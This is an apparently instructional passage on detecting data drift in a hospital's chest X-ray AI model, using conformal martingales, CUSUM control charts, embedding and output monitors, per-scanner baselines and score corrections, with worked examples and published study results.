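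Some sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital checks. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain one family, conformal test martingales, as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on the conformal p-value of each new case before seeing it. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so no strategy can expect to make money. One simple bet on small p-values multiplies the bettor's money by

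1.5 − p

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6, and the average multiplier is exactly 1.

If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). An alarm set at 20 times the starting value therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off when nothing has changed. Nine p-values of 0.1 in a row would trigger it, since each multiplies the money by 1.4 and 1.4⁹ is about 20.7.

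The classical version adds each case to the comparison set after scoring it, which keeps successive p-values independent. But after a shift, the new kind of image gradually becomes part of what counts as normal. The simple bet also loses money when there is no shift. After one ordinary day of 200 images, the bettor would typically have about 0.0001 units left and would have to win back the loss before a real shift could trigger the alarm. Prinster and colleagues spread the money over several strategies, including not betting. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, designed tests for changes that may start at any time. These tests control the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

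The 5% guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same cases is equally likely. A hospital's images are not exchangeable if flu arrives in winter and the sickest patients have an X-ray every morning. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested the guarantee on forecasts of weather, traffic, electricity use and similar data. With the alarm set at 20, all 135 runs on the real data raised an alarm, even though Han and Qu had added no errors to it, compared with at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data.

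Some of those alarms may reflect real changes, since nobody established that the real data was stable. But the full system also raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs on artificial data with no drift, where the only changes came from its own continual adjustments. A hospital with a fixed encoder and clusters avoids that cause, but weekends, seasons and repeat patients could still trigger alarms.

Han and Qu recommend testing any such monitor on data that should cause no alarms. Our hospital could run this test twice on its threshold weeks, once with the images in their real order and once with them shuffled. If alarms occur only in the real order, the order is causing them, and the hospital can't rely on the 5% guarantee.

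### Add up small changes with a CUSUM chart

A control chart plots a measure over time with limits for its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) says a well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a preset rate and detects important changes as quickly as possible. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits small, lasting changes because it adds up evidence from successive days.

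Bourazas (2026), in lecture notes titled *Statistical Process Control*, derives the chart from a comparison of two hypotheses. Let x be the day's average novelty score, with a usual average μ₀ and standard deviation σ, and suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise of δ. If the daily averages are normally distributed, the day's evidence for the rise is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] = (δ / σ²) × (x − μ₀ − δ/2)

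Here f₀ is the density of x on ordinary days and f₁ is its density after the rise. The factor δ/σ² never changes, so the hospital can drop it and add up x − μ₀ − k, where k = δ/2 is called the allowance. On ordinary days this quantity averages −k, so the total tends to fall. The chart resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, which prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later rise:

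S⁺ = max(0, previous S⁺ + x − μ₀ − k)

A second total detects a fall:

S⁻ = min(0, previous S⁻ + x − μ₀ + k)

The chart raises an alarm when S⁺ rises above a limit h or S⁻ falls below −h. Suppose the hospital measures everything in standard deviations, with k at 0.5 and h at 4:

| Day | Daily average above usual | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
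| 5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, although no single day reaches two standard deviations above normal. The total was last at zero on day 2, which suggests that the rise began on day 3.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the real ones. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of days between false alarms on one side of the chart:

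[exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1] / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

Watching both sides halves this time. Replacing k with k − δ gives the average delay in detecting a rise of δ. With k at 0.5, the results are:

| Limit h | Days between false alarms, both sides | Delay for a rise of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 days | 17 days |
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 469 | 10.3 days | 38 days |

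Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and delays detection of the larger rise by only four days. AIM-CU, a tool built by FDA researchers and presented at an SPIE conference, calculates the settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the detection delay.

These figures assume that the days are independent. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days cuts the time between false alarms from 200 days to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's value from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors. Our hospital should also subtract regular weekly and seasonal patterns.

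The figures also assume that the hospital knows μ₀ exactly. An estimate averaged over 91 independent days is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations. When h is 4, an estimate that is too low by that much shortens the time between false alarms on the upper side from about 338 days to about 173.

A CUSUM chart can track other measures too. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* (2025) applied one to the maximum mean discrepancy between older and newer cough recordings, using the relative change from each value to the next. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) charted the outputs of imaging models after adjusting for details such as age and sex. Suppose a model normally marks 20% of patients of a certain age and sex as positive, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive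 output. Each positive output adds about 0.51 to the total, and each negative output subtracts about 0.18. No ready formula gives h when the expected probability differs from patient to patient, so a hospital would have to find it by simulation.

### The evidence from breast imaging

*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tested CUSUM on a breast cancer model with images from Emory University's public collection. The chart tracked the model's test negativity rate, the share of exams it marks negative, which can be calculated without labels. It detected a sudden change of 1.5 times the rate's normal standard deviation in an average of five days, with about 293 days between false alarms. The paper also found that with an average of 40 cases a day, suitable settings gave a short detection delay and almost no false alarms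 in 60 days.

The group's earlier conference paper, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), describes a similar experiment in more detail. It used 12,800 cancer-free exams from as many patients, with 100 exams a day for 60 days before the change and 60 days after. The change was a filter that removed noise from the images, much as our hospital's new X-ray machine does. Specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, or about 1.6 standard deviations. With k at 0.5 standard deviations, the average results over 1,000 runs were:

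| Limit h, in standard deviations | Detection delay | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 days | 285 |
| 5 | 4.1 days | 990 |

These charts tracked specificity, which requires labels. The filter also made the model better at clearing healthy women, so the alarm reflected an improvement in specificity. The experiment contained no cancers, so it could not show whether the model missed more of them. The researchers assigned exams to days at random, which removed any weekday pattern, seasonal pattern or run of similar patients. A real clinic should therefore expect more frequent false alarms with the same settings.

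### The FDA study of distances and control charts

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest published test to our hospital's plan. The FDA-led team charted the distance between each image's embedding and the average embedding of the in-distribution training images. They used a single average, so they did not test clusters.

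For individual images, they set limits three standard deviations either side of the average training score. They compared embeddings from an autoencoder, an ordinary classifier and a network trained by contrastive learning, the approach behind SimCLR and SupCon. (Simple measures such as average brightness and texture had failed to distinguish chest X-rays from other medical images.) In the CT task, slices viewed from above or below were familiar, and slices viewed from the front or side were unfamiliar. In the chest task, the unfamiliar images were other kinds of scan, such as MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays. The table shows the results with cosine similarity:

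| Task | Embedding | Unfamiliar images flagged | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Autoencoder | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CT | Classifier | 98.0% | 17.0% |
| CT | Contrastive | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Chest X-ray | Autoencoder | 91.2% | 5.6% |
| Chest X-ray | Classifier | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Chest X-ray | Contrastive | 93.2% | 5.2% |

Mahalanobis distance caught slightly fewer unfamiliar images in all six comparisons. The CT results are less impressive than they look, because the two networks that did well had already learned to recognise the unfamiliar views from labelled examples. The chest X-ray classifier and contrastive networks did not have this advantage, because their developers had trained them only to distinguish healthy X-rays from abnormal ones.

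The last column shows how unreliable the three-standard-deviation rule can be. Normally distributed scores would give a rate of 0.27% in every row, but the actual rates ranged from 0.9% to 17%. At 200 images a day, those rates would produce between about two and 34 false flags daily. The skew of the scores may explain part of the excess, as may setting the limits with training images.

Two other tests involved subtler differences. With adult X-rays as the familiar images, the method flagged 85.4% of children's X-rays and 14.9% of adults'. With X-rays from one American collection as the familiar images, it flagged 85.2% of those from a Spanish hospital and 17.4% of the familiar ones. The same limit applied to the same familiar images would flag the same share in every test, so either the limits or the images must have differed from those behind the 0.9% figure. The Spanish test is the closest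 to our hospital's new machine, and a 17.4% false-flag rate would give us about 35 false flags a day.

The team then simulated 60 days of monitoring at 100 images a day and charted each day's average cosine similarity. In the CT and non-chest simulations, at most 1% of images were unfamiliar during the first 30 days.

| Unfamiliar images | Share after day 30 | Three-standard-deviation limits on the daily average | CUSUM |
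|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices from the wrong view | 3–5% | Alarm on day 34, then mostly within limits | Alarm within two days |
| Scans other than chest X-rays | 2–4% | Approached the limit | Alarm on day 31, the first day of the shift |
| Children's chest X-rays | 3–5% | Not tested | Alarm within a day, but also false alarms before the shift |

An average over 100 images dilutes three or four odd ones, so the daily limits were not very sensitive to them. CUSUM recovered the signal by adding up deviations over several days. The preprint *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* also varied the allowance k from 0.10 to 0.75. The detection delay rose from two days to four for CT and from one to two for non-chest images, and no setting produced false alarms.

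However, 30 days without a false alarm isn't enough to show that false alarms are rare. A chart that gave a false alarm every 60 days on average would still give none in 30 days about 60% of the time. The images in the first two simulations were also extreme, and a hospital could catch most of them more easily by checking the scan type recorded with each file.

The false alarms in the paediatric test are more relevant to a hospital looking for subtle changes. The team suggests that they arose partly because the children were up to 18 years old and some of their X-rays looked like adults'. That would make the shift harder to detect, but it doesn't explain why the chart raised alarms before the shift. The scores may simply have separated adults from children poorly, since the method flagged 14.9% of adult X-rays individually. The preprint notes that a larger k might have prevented some of the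 false alarms, at the risk of a longer delay.

### Choose thresholds from staff time and the cost of delay

For single-image flags, the main limit is how many images staff can review. Suppose a radiographer can check five flagged images a day. If 1% of images are novel, the 1% cut-off produces an average of 3.6 flags a day, which is within that limit. Doubling the false-flag rate to 2% might raise the share of novel images caught from 80% to 85%. Every ten days, the radiographer would then find one more novel image but also check 20 more ordinary ones.

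Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the department. *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* (Stanford Medicine, 2025) describes a different kind of monitor, which flags low-confidence predictions of bleeding in the brain. For scans without bleeding, its benefits outweighed the work of reviewing false alarms at bleeding rates typical of emergency departments.

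The hospital can first decide how many false alarms it is willing to investigate in a year, then divide them among its charts. Suppose it accepts four a year and has four charts: the daily flag count, one-day occupancy, seven-day occupancy and a CUSUM of the novelty score. Each chart can then have about one false alarm a year. For the flag count, a threshold of seven is too low because it gives a false alarm every 220 days, while a threshold of eight gives one about every 900 days.

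The threshold for occupancy is harder to set, because 91 threshold days are too few to estimate the divergence that chance would produce only once a year. They are enough for a rough estimate of the 95th percentile. If the days were independent, an alarm after two consecutive days above that value would give a false alarm about once every 420 days. The hospital can't use this rule for the seven-day window, because consecutive windows share six days. It could instead build many artificial weeks from threshold days, as in the permutation test, and set the threshold at the divergence that only about 0.3% of them exceed. This should give fewer than one separate false alarm a year, because false alarms from overlapping windows tend to come in runs.

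The hospital must also decide how serious a shift must be to matter. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing the largest tolerable drop in performance on clinical grounds before running any test. Suppose our hospital worries about sensitivity falling from 80% to 60%. With ten pneumonia patients a day, the model would then fail to move four of them up the queue each day instead of two.

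Suppose also that such a shift happens once every two years and raises the daily novelty score by one standard deviation, and that investigating a false alarm takes eight hours. The CUSUM figures above then give a price for each reduction in delay:

| Change in h | Days of delay saved per shift | Fewer patients missed per year | Extra hours on false alarms per year | Hours per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
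| From 5 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| From 4 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 16 |

If the hospital is willing to spend ten hours of staff time to get one pneumonia patient seen sooner, it should set h to 4. This gives about two false alarms a year, so the hospital must either raise its yearly limit from four false alarms to five or allow fewer on the other charts. A lower h would be justified for a model whose misses cause deaths. A hospital that can't estimate how often harmful shifts happen can repeat the calculation assuming one a year and then one every five years, to see whether its choice changes.

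## Tell harmless equipment changes from harmful ones

Suppose our hospital starts using a new X-ray machine on a Monday, and it takes 40 of the 200 daily images. By Wednesday the monitor has raised an alarm, and most of the flagged images come from that machine. The alarm is correct because the data has changed. But whether the shift is harmful depends on how well the pneumonia model performs on the new images, which the embeddings don't measure.

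### Why a new machine moves the embeddings

Image networks usually begin with small filters that compare neighbouring pixels, so they respond to contrast, resolution and noise as well as to anatomy. If a machine increases contrast by 10%, a filter's response to the edge of a rib grows by 10%. Lower resolution spreads the edge over several pixels, so neighbouring pixels differ less and the response shrinks.

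Noise affects an image's embedding even where the image has no edges. A filter's responses to pure noise average zero, but many networks replace the negative responses with zero, which raises the average to about 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. If the new machine's smoothing cuts that standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.7, the average falls from 0.40 to 0.28. This happens at thousands of positions in every image, so a machine can shift all its embeddings in much the same direction, whoever the patient is.

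*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) measured how scanners affect the embeddings from 11 encoders, using images of white blood cells from four scanners. A simple classifier identified the scanner from an embedding with an average score of 0.997, where guessing would give 0.25. It identified the five cell types less well, averaging 0.891, where guessing would give 0.20. Much of the scanner effect looked like a constant offset for each scanner. The effect was harmful because it contributed to a collapse in performance when a cell classifier trained on one set of images was applied to images from a different scanner.

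The same thing happens with other kinds of scan. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, found that differences between batches of brain-activity scans often affected the embeddings of two foundation models more than diagnosis did. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that the CT scans with the most similar embeddings may share a scanner, a protocol or a reconstruction kernel (the filter that determines how sharp and noisy the image looks) instead of a clinical finding.

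Clusters can also reflect equipment. The MRI embeddings in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) group by manufacturer and even by scanner family, although the developers trained that encoder on acquisition details. If some of our hospital's eight clusters correspond to particular machines, sending patients to a different room will change cluster occupancy even if the patients are the same.

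### How an embedding can move without changing the output

The final layer of a typical classifier calculates its raw outputs o from the embedding z:

o = Wz + b

W is a table of weights with one row for each finding, and b is a list of constants. If a new machine adds δ to the embedding, the outputs become

W(z + δ) + b = Wz + b + Wδ

When Wδ is zero, the outputs don't change, and neither do the probabilities and decisions that depend on them. Suppose the embedding has two numbers and the only output is 3z₁ − 2z₂. The output is 1 at both (1, 1) and (3, 4), even though these points are 3.6 units apart.

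Large embeddings have a great many of these output-neutral directions. Each independent output removes only one, so a model with 1,024 numbers in its embedding and five independent outputs has 1,019 of them. The neutral part of any change is

δ_neutral = δ − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wδ

In the two-number example, a change of (2, 0) raises the output by 6. The neutral part of that change is about (0.62, 0.92), and the remaining (1.38, −0.92) produces the entire rise.

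The distance to a centroid includes both the part of a shift that affects predictions and the neutral part that doesn't, so a cluster monitor can raise an alarm over a change that affects no predictions. A hospital with access to the model's final layer could calculate how much of a shift is neutral. Our hospital uses a separate encoder, so it can only check whether the vendor's probabilities changed when the embeddings did.

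### Compare embedding alarms with output alarms

Badea and colleagues tested the difference between these two kinds of alarm in a study published in October 2026. They ran two public chest X-ray classifiers on 2,000 images and looked at five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. One classifier was trained on the CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR, and the test images came from a third collection.

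They then altered the images in ten ways: changing the brightness, changing the contrast, changing the brightness curve, adding noise, blurring, rotating, lowering the resolution, covering the centre, darkening the edges, and combining brightness changes, blur and noise. They applied each alteration at three strengths, which gave 30 conditions and 60 tests across the two models. In each test, they compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images using an approximate form of MMD, once on embeddings reduced to 64 principal components and once on the five raw outputs.

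The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. With the weakest alterations, the rates were 90% and 45%. Both monitors raised alarms 3% to 7% of the time on unaltered images, so false alarms don't explain the gap.

The researchers also constructed changes that could not affect the outputs. They took the direction in which the reference embeddings varied most, removed the part that influenced any of the model's 18 outputs, and added the rest to every embedding in three sizes. The embedding monitor raised an alarm for all six combinations of model and size. The output monitor raised none, and no output moved by more than a rounding error. By the monitor's own measure, the constructed changes were larger than most of the 30 image alterations but still within their range. (These tests compared the same images before and after the change, so their rates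 are not comparable with the 97% and 52%.)

For the ordinary alterations, about 87% of the squared movement in the embeddings did not affect the five outputs in the median condition. The other 13% was still about 26 times the share expected from a random direction, so altering an image tends to disturb the features that the model uses.

Embeddings are not always more sensitive than outputs, however. When the team repeated the study with two later network designs, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS, the embedding monitor again raised more alarms across the 30 conditions (28 and 29, compared with 20 and 16 for the output monitor). But the result reversed when the team made the smallest change to the embeddings that would raise all five outputs equally. The output monitor raised an alarm for all four of the larger changes, which also made the predictions worse, while the embedding monitor missed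 them all. A change in the embeddings can be large enough to worsen predictions but too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between patients.

### Which signals predicted worse predictions

An alarm is more useful if its size indicates how much damage to expect. Badea and colleagues measured damage mainly with the Brier score, where higher is worse. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). If the model gives a patient with pneumonia a 0.8 probability of having it, the squared difference for that patient is 0.04.

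For each signal, they fitted a simple relationship between its size and the change in Brier score, using nine of the ten kinds of alteration in one model. They then used that relationship to predict the change for the tenth kind in the other model. The table shows the average prediction error.

| Signal | Average error |
|---|---|
| Change in the average probability | 0.0068 |
| Change in the average raw output | 0.0104 |
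| MMD on probabilities | 0.0126 |
| MMD on raw outputs | 0.0131 |
| No signal, only the average damage from the other nine kinds | 0.0148 |
| Change in the average embedding | 0.0153 |
| MMD on embeddings | 0.0164 |

Only the first three signals clearly beat guessing the average after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. The embedding signals detected almost every alteration but did no better than guessing the average.

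The probabilities had an advantage partly because the Brier score is calculated from them. The ranking reversed for the loss of AUROC. MMD on embeddings had an error 43% below the guess's, and the change in average probability had an error 63% above it. A model can raise every patient's probability without changing the order of the patients, which leaves AUROC unchanged. A hospital should therefore decide which kind of damage it wants to detect before choosing a signal.

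The study's software alterations may not match the effects of a real machine, which can change contrast, noise and sharpness together. The two main models were also weak on the third collection, where their average AUROCs, 0.733 and 0.714, were below the 0.75 minimum the team had set in advance. The two later models passed 0.75, but the team added them after the main analysis and tested them on the same images. None of the monitors used clustering. A cluster monitor would probably raise many of the same alarms, because distances to centroids also include neutral movement, but nobody has measured how many.

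Our hospital should plot the vendor's probabilities for the new machine beside the novelty scores. If only the novelty scores have changed, Badea and colleagues recommend investigating the machine, the image processing and the image routing before concluding that the model has deteriorated. But steady probabilities don't prove that the model is still accurate. If the new machine's smoothing hides one faint pneumonia a day and makes one healthy patient's lungs look hazy, the number of high probabilities stays the same, but the healthy patient moves ahead of the patient with pneumonia in the queue.

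### Identify the kind of shift

A rise in the model's scores could come from the machine or from an outbreak of pneumonia. Roschewitz and colleagues, whose detection tests helped our hospital choose its encoder, also developed a method for separating prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two. They presented it in 2025 at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. It needs labels for the reference set but none for the new images:

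1. Compare the new batch with the reference set, using Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's outputs and MMD on embeddings from a self-supervised encoder. Stop if neither finds a difference.
2. Estimate from the outputs how common the disease is in the new batch.
3. Resample the reference set until the disease is equally common there.
4. Compare the embeddings again. If the difference has disappeared, the method reports prevalence shift.
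5. If the difference remains, covariate shift is present, so compare the outputs again. If they differed in step 1 but no longer do, the method reports both kinds of shift. Otherwise, it reports covariate shift alone.

Suppose 5% of the reference images show pneumonia, and step 2 gives an estimate of 15% for the new batch. The hospital would draw 15 pneumonia images for every 85 others from the reference set and repeat the comparison. If the new batch now looks ordinary, an outbreak is the more likely explanation.

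With batches of 500 images (or 250 mammography exams), the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. Our new machine would take almost two weeks to produce 500 images.

Step 2 is the weak point for a hospital with new equipment, because hazier images can look like extra pneumonia and raise the estimated prevalence. The resampled reference set then has higher scores too, and the method may report a mixed shift when only the machine has changed. A conference reviewer similarly objected that, without labels, it is hard to tell a real change in prevalence from a model that works poorly on new data. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they use embeddings as well as outputs. Their accuracy figures support them, but nearly all their tests changed the proportions of scanners or sites already in the reference set, whereas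 our hospital's machine is entirely new.

The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both count as covariate shift. The researchers suggest adding details such as the scanner and the patient's sex, but these would reveal only changes in what the hospital records. Even when the method identifies the kind of shift correctly, it doesn't measure the effect on performance. Another reviewer pointed out that the team hadn't tested whether knowing the kind of shift leads to a better correction.

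### Trace the shift to a machine

The quickest check is to compare the date of the alarm with an equipment log. The log should record installations, repairs, software versions and changes to imaging protocols for every machine, along with updates to the AI model. Image files usually contain the machine's identifier and often its software version, so the hospital can fill in some of the log automatically and catch updates that nobody reported.

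An alarm can follow a logged event by coincidence. If the hospital logs two events a month and accepts any event in the seven days before an alarm as its explanation, up to 46% of all days fall in the seven days after an event. Nearly half of the alarms unrelated to equipment could then appear to have an equipment cause. Staff could easily miss a flu outbreak that began in the same week as an installation.

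The next check is to compare similar images. If the new machine is in the emergency department, its patients differ from those on the wards, so their embeddings would differ even if the machines were identical. The hospital should therefore compare images of standing adults from the new and older machines, taken with the same view and protocol. The blood-cell study made a similar comparison, one cell type at a time. Its classifier still identified the scanner with an average score of 0.990, so the mix of cells did not explain the result.

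The hospital should also compare each older machine's recent images with its earlier ones. If images of standing adults have looked different on every machine since Monday, the new machine can't fully explain the change.

These comparisons remove differences in the mix of patients, including ones that matter. Suppose the hospital now sends all its children to the new machine, and the model works badly on children. Comparing only standing adults would not reveal this problem.

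### Image the same thing twice

The cleanest comparison is to scan the same object on both machines. A phantom, a test object that imitates the body and never changes, can show differences in contrast, noise and resolution within an hour. But a phantom doesn't reproduce diseases such as pneumonia, and an encoder trained on other images doesn't represent it much like a patient. So a small change in the phantom's embedding is weak evidence about how patients' embeddings will shift.

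Images of the same patients are more informative. Pathologists can get them easily by scanning one slide of tissue on several scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses such pairs to train a small network that moves the embeddings of two scans of the same specimen closer together and pushes apart those of different specimens from the same scanner. A second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so our hospital would have to rely mostly on patients who need two images anyway, such as someone X-rayed on the old machine in the morning and on the new one that evening. The patient's lungs may have changed in between, so the hospital should compare these pairs with pairs taken equally far apart on the old machine alone.

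When only the processing software changes, the hospital can avoid a second exposure by processing the same raw image with both versions. This works only if the hospital has kept the raw images. The NHS breast screening programme doesn't routinely keep them because of the cost of storage, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*.

For each pair, the hospital should record the change in the model's probability as well as the change in the embedding. This can reveal when one patient's score rises and another's falls by the same amount, which daily totals hide. But 50 pairs would include only two or three patients with pneumonia, too few to measure sensitivity. Even if no patient in the sample crosses the model's threshold in either direction, the true share of patients who would cross it could be as high as about 6%.

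### Keep a baseline for each machine

Once the hospital knows that the new machine's images look different, it can stop the same alarm from going off every day by giving each machine its own reference set and comparing the machine's new images with that set. At 40 images a day, collecting 2,000 reference images takes 50 days. The hospital should keep this provisional set separate from the main reference set.

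Once the new machine has its own baseline, monitoring will raise an alarm if the machine's detector starts to fail or its software changes. But as with any local reference data, problems that date from the machine's first 50 days can become part of the baseline.

The same reasoning applies to the model's decision threshold. Blum and colleagues found that one mammography model missed a third of the cancers on Philips images. They also chose the best threshold for each machine, in place of the shared threshold of 23 on the model's scale of 0 to 100.

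| Machine | Own threshold | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Specificity, shared threshold | Specificity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 90.5% | 87.8% | 76.9% | 87.6% |
| GE | 30 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 16 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 95.4% | 92.0% |

Separate thresholds cut the share of women the model marked as suspicious from 18.6% to 12.7% overall. But on the Philips machine, the model missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the two radiologists who read each image without AI missed only 2. The researchers conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using the model on some machines. They chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same women, so the real figures are probably a little worse.

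### Correct for the machine

Instead of keeping separate baselines, a hospital can try to remove the machine's effect. For embeddings, the simplest correction subtracts the new machine's average and adds the reference average:

z′ = z − m_new + m_ref

This correction suits the constant offset that the blood-cell study found, but it also removes real differences between patients. Suppose standing images lie at 0 on some axis and bedside images at 4. If 30% of the reference images are bedside images, the reference average is 1.2. If the new machine serves intensive care and 60% of its images are bedside images, its average is 2.4, even if both machines would produce identical images of the same patient. The correction moves every new image by −1.2, so standing images end up at −1.2 and bedside images at 2.8. The hospital can avoid this by calculating the offset from similar patients on each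 machine.

A more serious danger is that correcting the monitor's embeddings stops the alarm without changing the images the vendor's model receives, so the model keeps making any mistakes it was already making.

Correcting the model's outputs at least changes the decisions. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, did this without labels by matching the scores from a new scanner to the scores from a familiar one:

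p′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(p))

F_new(p) is the share of the new scanner's scores at or below p, and F_ref⁻¹ gives the score with the same rank on the familiar scanner. If 90% of the new scanner's scores are at or below 0.30, and 90% of the familiar scanner's scores are at or below 0.50, then 0.30 becomes 0.50.

The team trained a breast cancer model and set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal. On images from an IMS Giotto scanner, the correction raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE images, it hardly changed the index but largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The correction needed as few as 250 cases from the new scanner. It also adapted quickly to a simulated software update that sharpened the images, using a running window of the previous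 two weeks.

The first of the method's two assumptions is that the disease is about equally common among patients on both scanners. Suppose our pneumonia model catches 80% of cases and wrongly marks 10% of patients without pneumonia. On a normal day with ten cases in 200 images, it marks about 27 patients. In an outbreak with 30 cases in 200 images, it should mark about 41. A correction fitted to the outbreak's images would hold the number near 27 and leave some of the extra pneumonia patients at the back of the queue.

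The second assumption is that the model still ranks patients as well as before. The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it can't repair a drop in AUROC, and it can hide one because the corrected scores follow the familiar distribution however badly the model ranks patients. A hospital that uses this method should therefore run its output monitor on the uncorrected scores. The researchers advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can look for other causes. They also note that changing an authorised device's outputs may require agreement with regulators.

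### Check performance before calling a change harmless

Two cases in Appendix D of the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, show why knowing the cause of a shift is not enough to call it harmless. In the first, an AI tool's recall rate tripled after a breast screening site installed a routine software upgrade on its mammography system. The investigators traced the rise to changes in the images, including their contrast and processing. They set a new threshold for the upgraded software, which brought the recall rate back down, and the tool still caught most of the cancers that screening had found.

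Anyone with an equipment log could have fully explained this shift, and a method for identifying shifts should have classified it as a covariate shift. But knowing the cause and type of shift would not have prevented unnecessary recalls of healthy women. The investigators could treat the upgrade as harmless only after they had changed the threshold and checked the results against known cancers.

In the second case, the scanner stayed the same and the AI changed. After an update to a tool that measures lung nodules on CT, an audit compared both versions on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. A monitor that clusters embeddings from a separate encoder would have missed the change, because the images were identical. The audit doesn't show which version was right, because that requires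 an independent reading of the scans.

Our hospital therefore needs labeled images from its new machine. The machine takes 40 images a day and 5% of patients have pneumonia, so the hospital gets two cases a day and needs 25 days to collect 50. It could decide in advance to accept the machine if the model catches at least 35 of the 50. A model that still catches 80% of cases would pass about 97% of the time, and one that has fallen to 60% would pass about 10% of the time. The same 25 days provide about 950 patients without pneumonia, enough to measure a specificity of about 90% to within two percentage points.

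While the hospital waits some weeks longer for the labels, it can run the model on the new machine's images without letting the results affect the queue. If the model fails the test but its AUROC is as high on the new machine as on the old ones, a separate threshold for that machine may be enough. If the AUROC has fallen too, a lower threshold will catch more pneumonias only by sending more healthy patients to the front of the queue.

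## Find the shifts that the embedding hides

Our hospital's monitor raised an alarm within three days of the new X-ray machine's first images. A month without alarms is harder to interpret, because some harmful shifts leave the monitor's readings unchanged. This can happen in at least five ways, and each needs a different remedy:

| Why the monitor misses the shift | Example | What can reveal it |
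|---|---|---|
| The encoder discards the feature that changed | Many more patients have pacemakers | A second encoder, or several layers of the same one |
| A new disease resembles a known one | A new virus causes ordinary-looking pneumonia | Output monitoring, or a different medical test |
| The change affects only a small group | A new protocol alters children's X-rays | A separate window for that group |
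| The baseline keeps updating and follows a slow change | An X-ray detector gradually wears out | A fixed old baseline |
| The inputs stay the same but their meaning changes | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia | Labels for a random sample of recent cases |

### The encoder discards the feature that changed

Suppose an encoder takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs only x + y. The cases (3, 1) and (1, 3) both become 4. If all the reference cases were at (3, 1) and all the new ones are at (1, 3), the centroid is at 4, every new case lands exactly on it, and the novelty scores are zero. Cluster occupancy and MMD don't change either, because they use the same embeddings, and collecting more cases doesn't help. (The output-neutral movements in the chest X-ray experiments were different. Those changed the embedding, and only the final layer ignored them.)

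*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (Van Amersfoort, Smith et al., 2020) named this effect feature collapse. The paper's network learns a centroid for each class and treats an image as unfamiliar if its embedding is far from all of them. Training moves the embeddings of familiar images towards the right centroid but doesn't determine where those of unfamiliar images go, so they may also land near a centroid.

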